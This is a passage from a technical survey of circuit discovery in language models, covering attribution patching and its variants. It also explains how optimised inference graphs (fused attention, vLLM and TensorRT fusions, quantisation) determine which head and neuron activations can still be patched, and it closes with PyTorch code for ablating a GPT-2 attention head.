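| Indirect object | 34 | 9,735 | 0.466 | 0.169 |
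| Gendered pronouns | 32 | 3,291 | 0.337 | 0.070 |
| Later year | 9 | 3,366 | 0.048 | 0.044 |

Only on the task of choosing a later year was the circuit both much smaller and about as faithful. The indirect object circuit has no heads in layers 8 and 11, although the manual circuit has S-inhibition heads in layer 8 and the negative name mover 11.10. The reward for right answers encourages the method to drop negative heads, much as ACDC did when it maximised the logit difference. The missing S-inhibition heads are harder to explain, but the pruned network may be solving the task partly in a different way.

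The search took about six minutes and 6.3 GB of memory on GPT-2 small, and Haider and colleagues could run it on Llama 3.1 8B with a single 40 GB GPU. The search returns a list of components but not the connections between them.

### Are heads and neurons the right units?

A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and one concept may be spread over many neurons. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that heads and whole layers have the same problem, since none of these units always matches a single interpretable computation.

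The most common alternative is to train new units. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A transcoder uses similar features to predict a whole MLP's output from its input. Patching a feature means adding a multiple of its output vector to the residual stream or to the MLP's output. This requires only layer-sized tensors, which an optimised program is more likely to store than the activations of single heads or neurons.

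However, autoencoder features only approximate the original model, and the part they miss has no interpretation. Arora and colleagues add that training them takes a lot of compute and that a feature can split into several narrower ones when the dictionary is larger. In their tests, neurons gave circuits about as small and faithful as those from autoencoder features, so they argue that researchers should get as much as they can from neurons first. That seems reasonable for patching, where the main aim is to change something the model really computes, though a small circuit of neurons doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning.

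Braun and colleagues split up the weights instead of the activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, and look for a split in which each input needs only a few. They trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and divided its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 were ever used, with an average of 205 at each token position. Most of the subcomponents in the query and key matrices had weights in every head of their layer. The researchers treat this as only indirect evidence that the computation spans heads, but they also traced particular behaviours, such as attending to the previous token, across several heads.

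The decomposition is still imperfect. Keeping only the subcomponents marked as important raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Ablating any mixture of the unimportant subcomponents should leave the output nearly unchanged, but a 20-step search for a harmful mixture produced a KL divergence of 0.83, and a 160-step search produced 25.3. Braun and colleagues doubt that complete robustness to such a search is desirable, but a divergence that large means that whether subcomponents count as unimportant depends on how many steps the search runs.

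Anthropic's earlier graphs, whose nodes were transcoder features, show what an analysis can miss when it leaves heads out. They treated the attention weights as fixed and summed the contributions of all the heads that carried information from one feature to another. On the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", such a graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", but not why the model attended to that token instead of another. Kamath and colleagues write that for many prompts, the central part of the computation is which head carried an edge and why it attended where it did. In the banana example, the features feeding the two answers did not clearly explain the difference, but different heads carried them.

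They recovered this information by splitting each edge by head. Suppose a source feature has activation $f_s$ and output vector $d_s$, and a target feature in the next layer has $f_t$ and $d_t$. If $A^h$ is the weight with which head $h$ attends from the target's position to the source's, the part of the edge that passes through attention is

$$f_s f_t \sum_h A^h \,\big(d_s W_V^h W_O^h\big)\cdot d_t$$

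where $W_V^h$ is the head's value matrix. Each term is one head's share. Computing it requires that head's own attention weight, even though the nodes of the graph are features.

The heads still worked in groups. To stop the model from completing "Aunt Sally", the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, or fewer than half as many if they froze the other heads' attention. They suspect self-repair is why so many heads were needed. A group of heads may therefore be a better unit than a single head, but access to single heads is still useful because it lets researchers patch any group.

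### Counting the patches

A full sweep needs one patched run for every head and neuron at every token position. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 neurons. Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model still common in this research, has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and 14,336 neurons, and it is small next to the leading open models of 2026.

| | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 144 | 1,024 |
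| Neurons | 36,864 | 458,752 |
| Heads at 100 positions | 14,400 | 102,400 |
| Neurons at 100 positions | 3,686,400 | 45,875,200 |

At 100 patched runs per second, the neuron sweep for a single pair of prompts would take about 10 hours on GPT-2 small and more than five days on Llama. For 300 pairs, the Llama sweep would take more than four years. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

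Searching the edges between neurons is harder than searching individual neurons, because GPT-2 small has about 623 million pairs of neurons in different layers, before counting positions. Arora and colleagues kept their edge search manageable by first selecting the top 1,000 neurons.

Patching each component at all positions together, then testing separate positions only for the important components, saves many runs. However, it can miss a component whose effects at different positions cancel. Many newer models divide each MLP into "experts" and send each token to only a few of them. This increases the total number of neurons, but only those in the chosen experts contribute at a given token.

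### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Nanda proposed a shortcut called attribution patching. Let $m$ be the score of a run, such as the logit difference, and let $a$ be one internal value that a patch would replace with $\tilde a$. If the change is small, the effect on $m$ is roughly the size of the change times the slope of $m$ at the starting point. This is the first-order Taylor approximation:

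$$m(\tilde a) - m(a) \;\approx\; (\tilde a - a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

For a neuron, this is a product of two numbers. For a head output, it is a dot product of two vectors of width 64. The saving comes from backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, which finds the slope for every internal value in a single pass from the output back to the input. The whole procedure has four steps:

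1. Run the model on the prompt that supplies the replacement values, and save its activations.
2. Run it on the prompt to be patched, and save its activations too.
3. Run a backward pass from the score of the second run, and save the gradient for each activation.
4. For every component, multiply the difference between the two activations by the gradient.

In the two-layer network used earlier to explain edges, the linear approximation is more accurate for a small change than for a large one. On an input of 1, the network's output was 3² + 3 = 12. The slope of the output with respect to the first layer's result is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. Patching that result from 2 to 0 has an estimated effect of −14, but the true effect is −10. Patching it from 2 to 1.8 has an estimated effect of −1.4, and the true effect is −1.36.

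The two identities for heads and neurons show which values the method needs. If $g$ is the gradient of $m$ with respect to a layer's output at one position, the estimates are

$$\text{head } h:\ \big((\tilde r^h - r^h)W_O^h\big)\cdot g \qquad\qquad \text{neuron } i:\ (\tilde a_i - a_i)\,(w_i\cdot g)$$

So one gradient per layer is enough to score all of its heads or neurons, if the program also exposes $r^h$ or $a_i$. Within a layer, the heads' scores add up exactly to the layer's score. True effects need not add up, but attribution patching treats everything else as fixed, so it cannot detect redundant heads or other interactions.

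Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a prompt of 100 tokens. That sweep requires 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as long as four, since it uses two forward passes and one backward pass, which takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass. He found that it approximates activation patching decently for small pieces such as head outputs but poorly for the whole residual stream. He presents it as a way to find candidates, which researchers should then check by patching them.

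### Missed components and AtP\*

If researchers check the highest-scoring components with real patches, a score that is too high only wastes a run. A score that is far too low is more serious, because nobody will check that component. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied two common causes of these falsely low scores and proposed a corrected method called AtP\*.

The first cause is saturation, when a function is nearly flat at the starting point. Suppose a head can attend to two tokens, and the first one's score is higher by 8. The softmax gives it a weight of 0.9997. If patching its key makes the scores equal, the weight drops to 0.5. But the slope at the starting point is only about 0.0003, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.003.

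AtP\* fixes this by recalculating the softmax exactly with the patched query or key, then multiplying the change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes. However, it needs the attention weights, which some optimised kernels never store.

The second cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the score by 2.0 directly but lowers it by 1.8 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.2. If the linear approximation overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value. To avoid this, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. Blocking a layer that carries much of the indirect effect disrupts the cancellation, so the neuron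 gets a high score in that pass. The method then averages the absolute values of the scores. For a model with *L* layers, this step adds *L* backward passes.

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They patched components individually to find the true effects, then counted how many forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the largest effects. Attribution patching did better than every alternative that uses only forward passes, and AtP\* found components that attribution patching had missed. AtP\* was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated passages of text than on carefully matched prompts.

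The softmax correction greatly reduced the number of missed queries and keys. The repeated backward passes recovered some important neurons on single pairs of prompts, but they helped less over many pairs, because a cancellation on one pair often doesn't occur on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend full AtP\*, which uses both corrections, for a single pair. For a larger set, they suggest the softmax correction alone for attention and plain attribution patching for neurons. They measured how well the methods rank components, not how accurately the methods estimate effect sizes, so a score from AtP\* should not replace a patching result.

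Arora and colleagues handled the flat regions differently. Their method, RelP, leaves the forward pass unchanged but treats attention weights, normalisation divisors and part of each neuron's nonlinear function as constants in the backward pass. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over several points between the two values. RelP did better in almost all settings with one backward pass than Integrated Gradients did with ten. The circuit of 200 neurons was found with RelP.

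RelP treats the attention weights as constants, which blocks every path through queries and keys. It therefore assigns no credit to a component for changing where a later head attends, which is the main function of the S-inhibition heads. Anthropic's earlier graphs had the same limitation.

### When there is no backward pass

These estimates and Haider and colleagues' mask training all need gradients. A backward pass requires the derivative of every operator between the component and the output, and the intermediate values used to calculate those derivatives. An inference-only graph contains just the forward operators, and its runtime can discard each intermediate value once no later operator needs it. Attribution patching is therefore impossible in such a graph, even if the graph exposes every head and neuron.

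One solution is to compute the scores in an ordinary trainable copy of the model with the same weights, then patch the top candidates in the optimised graph. This requires memory for the backward pass. In Haider and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2 small, a gradient method for edges finished in 21 seconds but used 73 GB, mainly because it loaded the whole dataset as one batch. The copy must also behave like the optimised model, or the search may pick the wrong candidates.

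The other solution is to use forward passes more efficiently. Kramár and colleagues describe a method called subsampling, in which each run patches a random set of components together. A component's estimated effect is the average result of the runs that patched it minus the average of the runs that didn't, so every run provides some information about every component. The method assumes that effects roughly add up, and in their tests it needed more computation than attribution patching. The same random runs can also give an upper limit on the effect of any component that a gradient search has missed.

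### Tracing attention without patching

With ACC++, Franco and colleagues use the activations from a single forward pass to work out why each head attended where it did. The method needs no backward pass or patched runs.

Before the softmax, a head's attention score between two tokens depends on the residual stream at each token and on one fixed matrix, $\Omega = W_Q W_K^\top$, the product of the head's query and key matrices. If $x^d$ is the stream at the token doing the attending and $x^s$ the stream at the token it attends to, both as row vectors, the score is $x^d\,\Omega\,(x^s)^\top$, apart from scaling. (Models with biases or rotary position encoding need an adjustment to the vectors first.) Each stream is a sum of contributions from earlier components, and a standard factorisation called singular value decomposition splits $\Omega$ into pairs of directions. The score is therefore an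 exact sum, with one term for each combination of an earlier component and a direction. ACC++ then works as follows:

1. Choose a head and a token to which it attends strongly.
2. List every combination of earlier component and direction as a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight, using Integrated Gradients on that head's softmax alone.
4. Remove candidates from the sum, largest first, until the attention weight falls below a threshold.
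5. Repeat the process for any earlier heads that supplied those signals.

The trace starts from the components that contribute directly to the answer's logit. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the resulting graphs averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges, compared with 205 and 639 for an earlier version of the method. For Gemma-2 2B, the number of edges fell from 7,086 to 215. Automated descriptions were better than chance for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

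ACC++ cannot fully replace patching. The removals in step 4 are calculations about one head's attention weight, so they don't show what would happen to the model's answer. To test that, Franco and colleagues had to ablate signals in the running model, and this often affected task performance. The method also treats each MLP as a single component, so it can't find circuits of neurons. It needs only one forward pass, but it uses each earlier head's separate contribution to the residual stream, and an optimised program normally sums these contributions without storing them individually.

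## What does optimisation do to heads and neurons in the graph?

Fusion hides the values that pass between the operators it combines, so which head and neuron activations remain visible depends on where each fused operator begins and ends. Most optimised graphs expose head outputs, because attention and the output projection remain separate operators, but not attention weights, which stay inside the attention kernel. Neuron activations usually remain visible too, though sometimes only in rounded form.

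### One layer before and after compilation

In eager execution, Python runs the model one operation at a time. Each operation launches a kernel, a small program on the graphics processor (GPU) that reads its inputs from memory and writes its result back. Between operations, Python can call a hook, a function that a researcher attaches to read or replace the tensor at that point.

PyTorch's *Portable vLLM Model Inference Kernels in Helion* lists the kernels that vLLM, a serving engine, runs for one layer of a Qwen3 model. The 8-billion-parameter version has a residual stream of width 4,096, and each layer has 32 heads of width 128 and a gated MLP with 12,288 neurons. The matrix products take their inputs in FP8, an 8-bit number format, so the graph needs extra operations to convert activations. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, reduces the 16 kernels to 11.

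| Operations, in order | Kernels before | Kernels after | No longer stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalise the stream, convert to FP8 | 2 | 1 | Normalised input in full precision |
| Project to queries, keys and values | 1 | 1 | |
| Split the result, normalise queries and keys | 3 | 1 | Separate copies from before normalisation |
| Apply the position encoding | 1 | 1 | |
| Attention | 1 | 1 | |
| Convert head outputs to FP8 | 1 | 1 | |
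| Output projection | 1 | 1 | |
| Normalise the stream, convert to FP8 | 2 | 1 | Normalised input in full precision |
| First MLP projections | 1 | 1 | |
| Compute neuron activations, convert to FP8 | 2 | 1 | Neuron activations in full precision |
| Second MLP projection | 1 | 1 | |

The compiler fused only the small operations between the large ones. vLLM registers attention and the FP8 matrix products as custom operators, which the compiler cannot open and so cannot merge with neighbouring operations. These operators' inputs and outputs, including the head outputs, therefore stay in memory.

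Other compilers rewrite the algebra, so that some values are never computed at all. Qwen3's normalisation multiplies each token's vector by a single number and then applies fixed weights. Kothari, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Axon*, describe a compiler for Amazon's Trainium chips that can move the multiplication past the next matrix product. If $\rho$ holds one factor per token, then

$$(X \odot \rho)\,W = (XW)\odot\rho$$

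The two sides are equal, but a program that computes the right-hand side never produces the normalised input $X\odot\rho$, so a researcher who wants to patch an edge there would have to patch it somewhere else.

### The joint projection and the head axis

Ordinary model code doesn't multiply by each head's query, key and value matrices one at a time. It places the heads' query matrices side by side in one large matrix and does the same for the keys and values. An optimiser can then join these three matrices as well:

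$$X\,[W_Q,\,W_K,\,W_V] = [XW_Q,\,XW_K,\,XW_V]$$

In *Graph Surgeon*, El Kaddouri applies this step to DistilBERT, a small model with the same layer widths as GPT-2 small. The query, key and value matrices, each 768 × 768, become one 768 × 2,304 matrix. The graph then splits the result into three slices, which together contain every number from the separate projections. Counting heads from zero, head *h* has its query in columns 64*h* to 64*h* + 63 of the result, its key 768 columns later, and its value another 768 columns after that.

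In Qwen3-8B, the joint matrix has 6,144 columns, of which 4,096 are for queries and 1,024 each are for keys and values. The model uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key and one value. Each of the eight key-value pairs serves four heads, so replacing a slice of the keys changes where all four attend. No tensor holds a key for only one of them. This limit comes from the architecture, so it also applies to eager execution.

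A head in an optimised graph is usually one index along a tensor axis. Before attention, the program reshapes the queries to create this axis, so in GPT-2 small an *N* × 768 tensor becomes 12 × *N* × 64. A single batched operation then performs the same calculation for every head, and the heads don't mix until the output projection.

### Why fused attention leaves no table to patch

For a prompt of *N* tokens, a plain implementation of attention stores two *N* × *N* tables for each head, the scores before the softmax and the weights after it. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) showed that moving these tables to and from main memory takes much of attention's running time. An A100 GPU reads its main memory at up to 2 terabytes per second and its on-chip memory at about 19. But each of its 108 processing units has only 192 KB of on-chip memory, too little to hold one head's table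 for a 1,024-token prompt, which takes about 2 MB in 16-bit numbers.

FlashAttention does the whole calculation in one kernel, using tiles, blocks of queries and keys small enough to fit on the chip. The softmax makes this difficult, because every weight depends on a sum over the whole row of scores. The kernel gets around this by keeping three running quantities for each query: the largest score so far, $m$; a sum of exponentials, $\ell$; and an unfinished output vector, $o$. If $s_j$ is the query's score with token *j* and $v_j$ is that token's value vector, the kernel does the following:

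1. Load a tile *B* of keys and values, and compute the scores $s_j$ for that tile.
2. Update the maximum: $m' = \max(m,\ \max_{j\in B} s_j)$.
3. Update the sum: $\ell' = e^{m-m'}\,\ell + \sum_{j\in B} e^{s_j-m'}$.
4. Update the output: $o' = e^{m-m'}\,o + \sum_{j\in B} e^{s_j-m'}\,v_j$.
5. Discard the scores and continue with the next tile. After the last tile, divide $o$ by $\ell$ to get the head output.

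Subtracting the maximum stops the exponentials from becoming too large for the number format. The factor $e^{m-m'}$ adjusts the old totals to the new maximum. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) describes the running updates this way, whereas the original algorithm gets the same result by dividing by the current sum after every tile.

Suppose a query has scores of 0, ln 2, ln 4 and 0 with four tokens, whose values are the single numbers 10, 4, 1 and 6. The exponentials are 1, 2, 4 and 1, so the attention weights are 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, and the head output is 3.5. With two tokens per tile, the kernel gets there as follows:

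| | Maximum $m$ | Sum $\ell$ | Output $o$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first tile | ln 2 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 10 + 1 × 4 = 9 |
| After the second tile | ln 4 | 0.5 × 1.5 + 1 + 0.25 = 2 | 0.5 × 9 + 1 × 1 + 0.25 × 6 = 7 |

Dividing 7 by 2 gives 3.5, as before. The kernel never calculates the first token's weight of 1/8. When it processes that token, it calculates 0.5, which is relative to a provisional maximum and not yet divided by the full sum. It discards this number before it knows the sum. So even a researcher who modified the kernel to expose its internal values would find only tiles of scores and unnormalised exponentials, with no attention table to change.

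A researcher can still recompute the attention weights from the stored queries and keys. FlashAttention does this during training because the backward pass needs them. But the recomputed weights are a copy, so editing them does not change the output of the forward pass.

Later versions keep this design. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) holds score tiles in a new on-chip memory on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and skips the rescaling when it isn't needed. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) replaces the running maximum with a fixed number, which removes the repeated corrections to the output.

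The head outputs remain available because the kernel returns them. In TensorRT, NVIDIA's inference compiler, the attention layer has one output with the same shape as the queries, including the head axis, according to the interface description on Docs.rs. Project DMX's *Beyond Hidden States* similarly reports that its tool for recording activations in vLLM captures queries, keys, values and head outputs, but can't capture attention scores or weights while a fused kernel is in use.

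### The output projection

Even ordinary model code never computes a head's contribution $r^h W_O^h$ separately, so turning off optimisations doesn't recover it. In Qwen3-8B, each of the 4,096 output coordinates is a sum of 4,096 products, 128 from each head. The kernel adds these products in blocks that suit the hardware, and it need not finish one head's total before starting on another.

Quantisation, the conversion to a low-precision format, can affect the head outputs just before this step. vLLM's *Fusion torch.compile passes* describes a fusion, off by default, in which the attention kernel converts its output to FP8 or a four-bit format, so the full-precision head outputs never reach memory.

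### What happens to the neurons

Each neuron in a gated MLP needs two projections of the input, a gate value $g_i$ and an "up" value $u_i$. Its activation in Qwen3 is

$$a_i = \text{SiLU}(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad \text{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

where SiLU is a smooth function similar to GELU. vLLM merges the two projections into one matrix with 24,576 columns, so neuron *i* has its gate value in column *i* and its up value 12,288 columns later. Another kernel reads both halves and writes the 12,288 activations. The gate and up values therefore survive as slices, but $\text{SiLU}(g_i)$ on its own doesn't reach memory.

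GPT-2's MLP has no gate, so a compiler can fuse the nonlinear function into the end of the first matrix product. ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's engine for models in the ONNX exchange format, can do this on CPUs. It can also combine adding the bias with GELU on both CPUs and GPUs. The neuron activations after GELU are still stored, as in the earlier example of a partly fused MLP.

Fusing the activation function with quantisation has a larger effect, because the second projection then reads rounded neurons and the unrounded values aren't kept in memory. In the Qwen3 example, each token gets its own scale factor, chosen to fit its largest activation into the FP8 range. The usual FP8 format for activations represents numbers up to 448. If a token's largest activation is 8.96, the scale is 0.02, and an activation of 1.02 becomes 51. FP8 can't represent 51, so the kernel stores 52, which corresponds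 to 1.04. A patched value of 12 would become 600 at this scale, which is above the maximum of 448. The four-bit format is coarser, with only 15 distinct values before scaling.

The choice of matrix kernel can determine whether this fusion happens. PyTorch also lists the operations for Qwen3 with a different FP8 scheme and DeepGEMM, a library of matrix kernels. vLLM's quantisation fusions don't support DeepGEMM's scale format, so the layer has 14 kernels instead of 11 and the full-precision neurons stay in memory. Knowing the model and engine is therefore not enough to tell whether a neuron is available in full precision.

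As with heads, the final matrix product sums the neurons' contributions $a_i w_i$ without producing them individually.

### Whole blocks as one operator

Even if an attention operator is opaque, every head remains accessible as long as the operator stops before the output projection. TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving engine, implements all common variants of attention with a single operator, `gpt_attention`, according to NVIDIA's *Multi-Head, Multi-Query, and Group-Query Attention*. *FORGE-UGC* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) describes a compiler for Intel's neural processors that searches the graph for the separate steps of attention and replaces each match with one call. If such an operator also included the output projection, it would return only the sum of the heads' contributions, so nothing outside the operator could change a single head.

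For an MLP, the equivalent boundary is just before the second projection. TensorRT has an operator for mixture-of-experts MLPs that extends fusion past this boundary. According to NVIDIA's *Working with Transformers*, it returns one tensor of the same shape as its input, holding the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs. The neuron activations exist only inside the operator, in FP8, so the graph has no tensor in which to patch them. The operator currently requires four-bit weights and one generation of NVIDIA hardware, so this affects few models. Kothari and colleagues also generate fused kernels for gated MLPs and grouped-query attention on Trainium, and larger fused blocks may become more common as compilers begin to build them automatically.

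### Names, traces and replay

Some optimisations leave a value in memory but make it harder to find. Constant folding calculates in advance any part of the graph that doesn't depend on the input. When El Kaddouri's compiler joins the three projection matrices, constant folding stores the joined matrix and the original three disappear from the graph. This removes no activations, since activations depend on the input, but a script that looks for the query matrix by name will fail. ONNX Runtime also deletes operators that pass their input through unchanged. It may therefore remove an identity operator that a researcher inserted only to mark a place for patching.

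Fusion changes the names of operators too. According to NVIDIA's *Layer Fusion Catalog*, TensorRT usually gives a fused layer a name that contains the names of both original layers, and its build log shows which fusions took place. Where names are missing, a tensor's shape helps identify it. In Qwen3-8B, for example, a tensor with 12,288 columns is most likely the neuron activations.

Many compilers also start from a static trace, a fixed record of a model's tensor operations without most of the Python code around them. A hook added to the Python model after tracing has no effect on the traced graph. A trace can fix the input size as well. El Kaddouri's graphs accept one sequence of exactly 128 tokens, so a 14-token prompt needs padding.

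A CUDA graph records a whole sequence of GPU kernels. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* explains that vLLM records one graph for each of several batch sizes when it starts, and later replays the recording instead of launching the kernels one by one. The kernels still write the same tensors, but Python does not run between them during a replay, so a hook that fired during the recording won't fire again. The `--enforce-eager` option turns off CUDA graphs.

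vLLM also joins all current requests into one long sequence. Token 10 of a prompt may therefore be row 300 of the tensor, and a researcher needs to know where each request begins to patch the right position.

### Heads on several GPUs

Large models often don't fit on one GPU. Tensor parallelism divides each layer's weights between several GPUs, usually by giving each one some of the heads and some of the neurons. With four GPUs, each would hold 8 of the 32 heads in each layer of Qwen3-8B. Counting from zero, head 19 would be head 3 on the third GPU, and only that GPU would have its output. Each GPU multiplies its head outputs by its own part of the output projection, which gives the combined contribution of its eight heads. An all-reduce operation then adds the four results and gives every GPU the total.

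vLLM can fuse the all-reduce with the next two steps, which add the total to the residual stream and normalise it. This is the default on recent NVIDIA GPUs when a model runs on more than one of them, though vLLM applies it only to small batches. The layer's complete output then doesn't need a tensor of its own, since the kernel can add it directly to the stream. That makes whole-layer patching harder, even though each head output is still available on its own GPU.

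TensorRT can split the sequence across GPUs instead of the heads. NVIDIA's *Multi-Device Attention* describes dividing the keys and values by token position, so each GPU processes only part of the sequence. A key or value patch must then go to the GPU that holds the patched token's position.

### How far the runtimes go

ONNX Runtime sorts its optimisations into three levels and turns them all on by default. The first covers constant folding and simple fusions, the second covers fused attention and GELU, and the third changes how tensors are laid out in memory on CPUs. None of the listed fusions covers an entire MLP. ONNX Runtime's *Transformer Model Optimization Tool Overview* warns that most of its transformer fusions need an exact match in the graph, so exporting a model with a different software version can prevent a fusion.

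ONNX Runtime lets users choose an optimisation level and save the optimised graph, and its transformer tool can turn some fusions on or off, so a researcher can compare the saved graphs directly. Kumar and Jha call the optimisation pipeline opaque because it doesn't report what each individual step did, but this is overstated for patching purposes.

TensorRT gives less access after compilation. It compiles the network into an engine for particular hardware and provides a tool for inspecting it. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Inspector*, the tool's report includes layer types, precisions and the dimensions of intermediate tensors. The report can show that a tensor of head outputs exists, but it doesn't contain the tensor's values.

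Whether torch.compile preserves an intermediate tensor depends on whether it can optimise the operators around it. The compiler readily fuses normalisation, activation functions and quantisation, but it cannot fuse them into custom operators. Developers who wrap kernels in custom operators for speed therefore also preserve the kernels' input and output tensors.

vLLM adds its own fusions to those of torch.compile and has a switch for each one. Turning off a switch may not be enough, however. vLLM notes that on NVIDIA GPUs, torch.compile often generates a faster fused kernel for activation and quantisation than vLLM's own, so vLLM's switch applies only when one of the operations uses a custom kernel. The compiler may therefore still fuse the two after a researcher has turned vLLM's version off.

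### Speed and memory

Fused attention saves far more than the other fusions. Dao and colleagues measured a forward and backward pass through attention with GPT-2 medium's dimensions, using 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens on an A100. FlashAttention reduced memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, even though it did 13% more arithmetic. Its extra memory grows linearly with sequence length, while a full attention table grows with the square of the length.

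For a prompt of 32,768 tokens, the attention weights of one Qwen3-8B layer would take 69 GB in 16-bit numbers, compared with 0.27 GB for the head outputs. For 100 tokens, the weights would take only 0.64 MB. Most circuit studies use short prompts, so running them without fused attention uses little extra memory.

Newer attention kernels are mainly compared with other fused kernels. Zadouri and colleagues report that FlashAttention-4 runs up to 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's library on a B200 GPU, and up to 2.7 times as fast as an implementation in Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. Stashuk and colleagues improve on FlashAttention-4 by 7.3% on average across 24 settings.

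vLLM estimates much smaller gains for most of its other fusions, measured on the speed of the whole model and not only the fused step:

| Fusion in vLLM | Speedup | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron activation and quantisation | 1–4% | On in some configurations |
| Normalisation and quantisation | 1–4% | On in some configurations |
| Query and key normalisation and position encoding | 2–3% | Off |
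| Attention and quantisation | 3–7% | Off |
| All-reduce and normalisation | 5–20% | On for several recent NVIDIA GPUs |

These figures vary with the model, batch size and hardware. In El Kaddouri's tests, joining the query, key and value projections made DistilBERT 11.8% faster on a CPU but about 1% slower on a GPU. The CPU was running without its vector instructions, so the gain on a normal setup could differ.

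CUDA graphs save the time needed to launch each kernel. In PyTorch's tests with kernels written in the Helion language, this overhead was tens of microseconds per launch, which can be longer than a small kernel takes to run. By contrast, keeping full-precision neurons in memory slows inference by only a few percent, according to vLLM's figures, so speed is rarely a good reason to do without them in a patching experiment.

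### What survives

| Value wanted | Optimisation | Can it still be reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised input to a layer | Fused with quantisation | Only in low precision |
| Normalised input to a layer | Scaling moved after the matrix product | No, never computed |
| One head's query | Joint projection | Yes, as a slice |
| One head's key or value | Joint projection with grouped-query attention | Only together with the heads that share it |
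| Query or key before position encoding | Normalisation fused with position encoding | Not in its normalised form |
| One attention weight | Fused attention | No, never computed in final form |
| One head's output | Fused attention | Yes, as one index on the head axis |
| One head's output | Attention fused with quantisation | Only in low precision |
| One head's output | Attention and output projection in one operator | No |
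| One head's contribution to the stream | Output projection, even in eager execution | No, never computed separately |
| A neuron's gate or up value | Merged projections | Yes, as a slice |
| A neuron before its activation function | Activation fused into the matrix product | No |
| A neuron's activation | Activation fused into the matrix product | Yes |
| A neuron's activation | Activation fused with quantisation | Only in low precision |
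| A neuron's activation | Whole MLP as one operator | No |
| One neuron's contribution to the stream | Second MLP projection, even in eager execution | No, never computed separately |
| A head or neuron | Tensor parallelism | Yes, on the GPU that holds it |
| A layer's complete output | All-reduce fused with the addition to the stream | Not as a separate tensor |
| Any stored activation | Constant folding and renaming | Yes, possibly under another name |
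| Any stored activation | CUDA graph replay | In memory, but Python hooks don't run |

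## Which heads and neurons can still be ablated without changing the graph?

In most optimised graphs, a researcher can still ablate any single head or neuron. The attention kernel writes all of a layer's head outputs side by side into one tensor, which the output projection reads. The MLP's last matrix product also reads one tensor, which holds all the layer's neuron activations. Overwriting one head's or neuron's slice of the relevant tensor patches that component. If the runtime doesn't let other code run between its kernels, the researcher can still produce a zero or mean ablation by editing the model's weights in advance.

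### A head as a slice

Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small is one of the three name movers in the indirect object circuit. Each head outputs 64 numbers, so this head occupies columns 9 × 64 = 576 to 639 of a 768-column tensor. In vLLM's code for GPT-2, the attention kernel's result goes straight into the output projection (`attn.c_proj`), so the head's slice is available at that projection's input.

The PyTorch code below patches this slice in Transformers, Hugging Face's library of model implementations. It uses a pre-hook, which runs just before the output projection and can change the projection's input.

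```python
cols = slice(9 * 64, 10 * 64)                # columns 576 to 639
proj = model.transformer.h[9].attn.c_proj    # layer 9's output projection

def run(tokens, value=None):
    saved = {}
    def hook(module, args):
        x = args[0].clone()
        saved["r"] = x[..., cols].clone()
        if value is not None:
            x[..., cols] = value
        return (x,)
    handle = proj.register_forward_pre_hook(hook)
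    with torch.no_grad():
        logits = model(tokens).logits
    handle.remove()
    return logits, saved["r"]

_, clean_r = run(clean)              # head outputs on the clean prompt
_, ref_r = run(reference)            # and on a batch of reference prompts
mean_r = ref_r.mean(dim=(0, 1))      # 64 numbers

zero_logits, _ = run(clean, 0.0)             # zero ablation
mean_logits, _ = run(clean, mean_r)          # mean ablation
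patched_logits, _ = run(corrupted, clean_r)  # cross-input patching
```

The last line needs two prompts with the same number of tokens because it copies the head output position by position. To patch only the last token, the hook would write a value for that token alone to `x[:, -1, cols]`. The mean covers all positions, so the reference prompts should not contain padding.

The hook is easy to attach to the wrong tensor. *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, from the documentation of the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, lists one hook at the input of the output projection (`blocks.9.attn.o.hook_in` for this layer) and another at the attention layer's output. Both tensors usually have the same shape, and slicing the second is the mistake Huang found. Zeroing all 768 columns is a quick test. The result is the projection's bias at every position if the hook is in the right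 place, and all zeros if it is on the layer's output.

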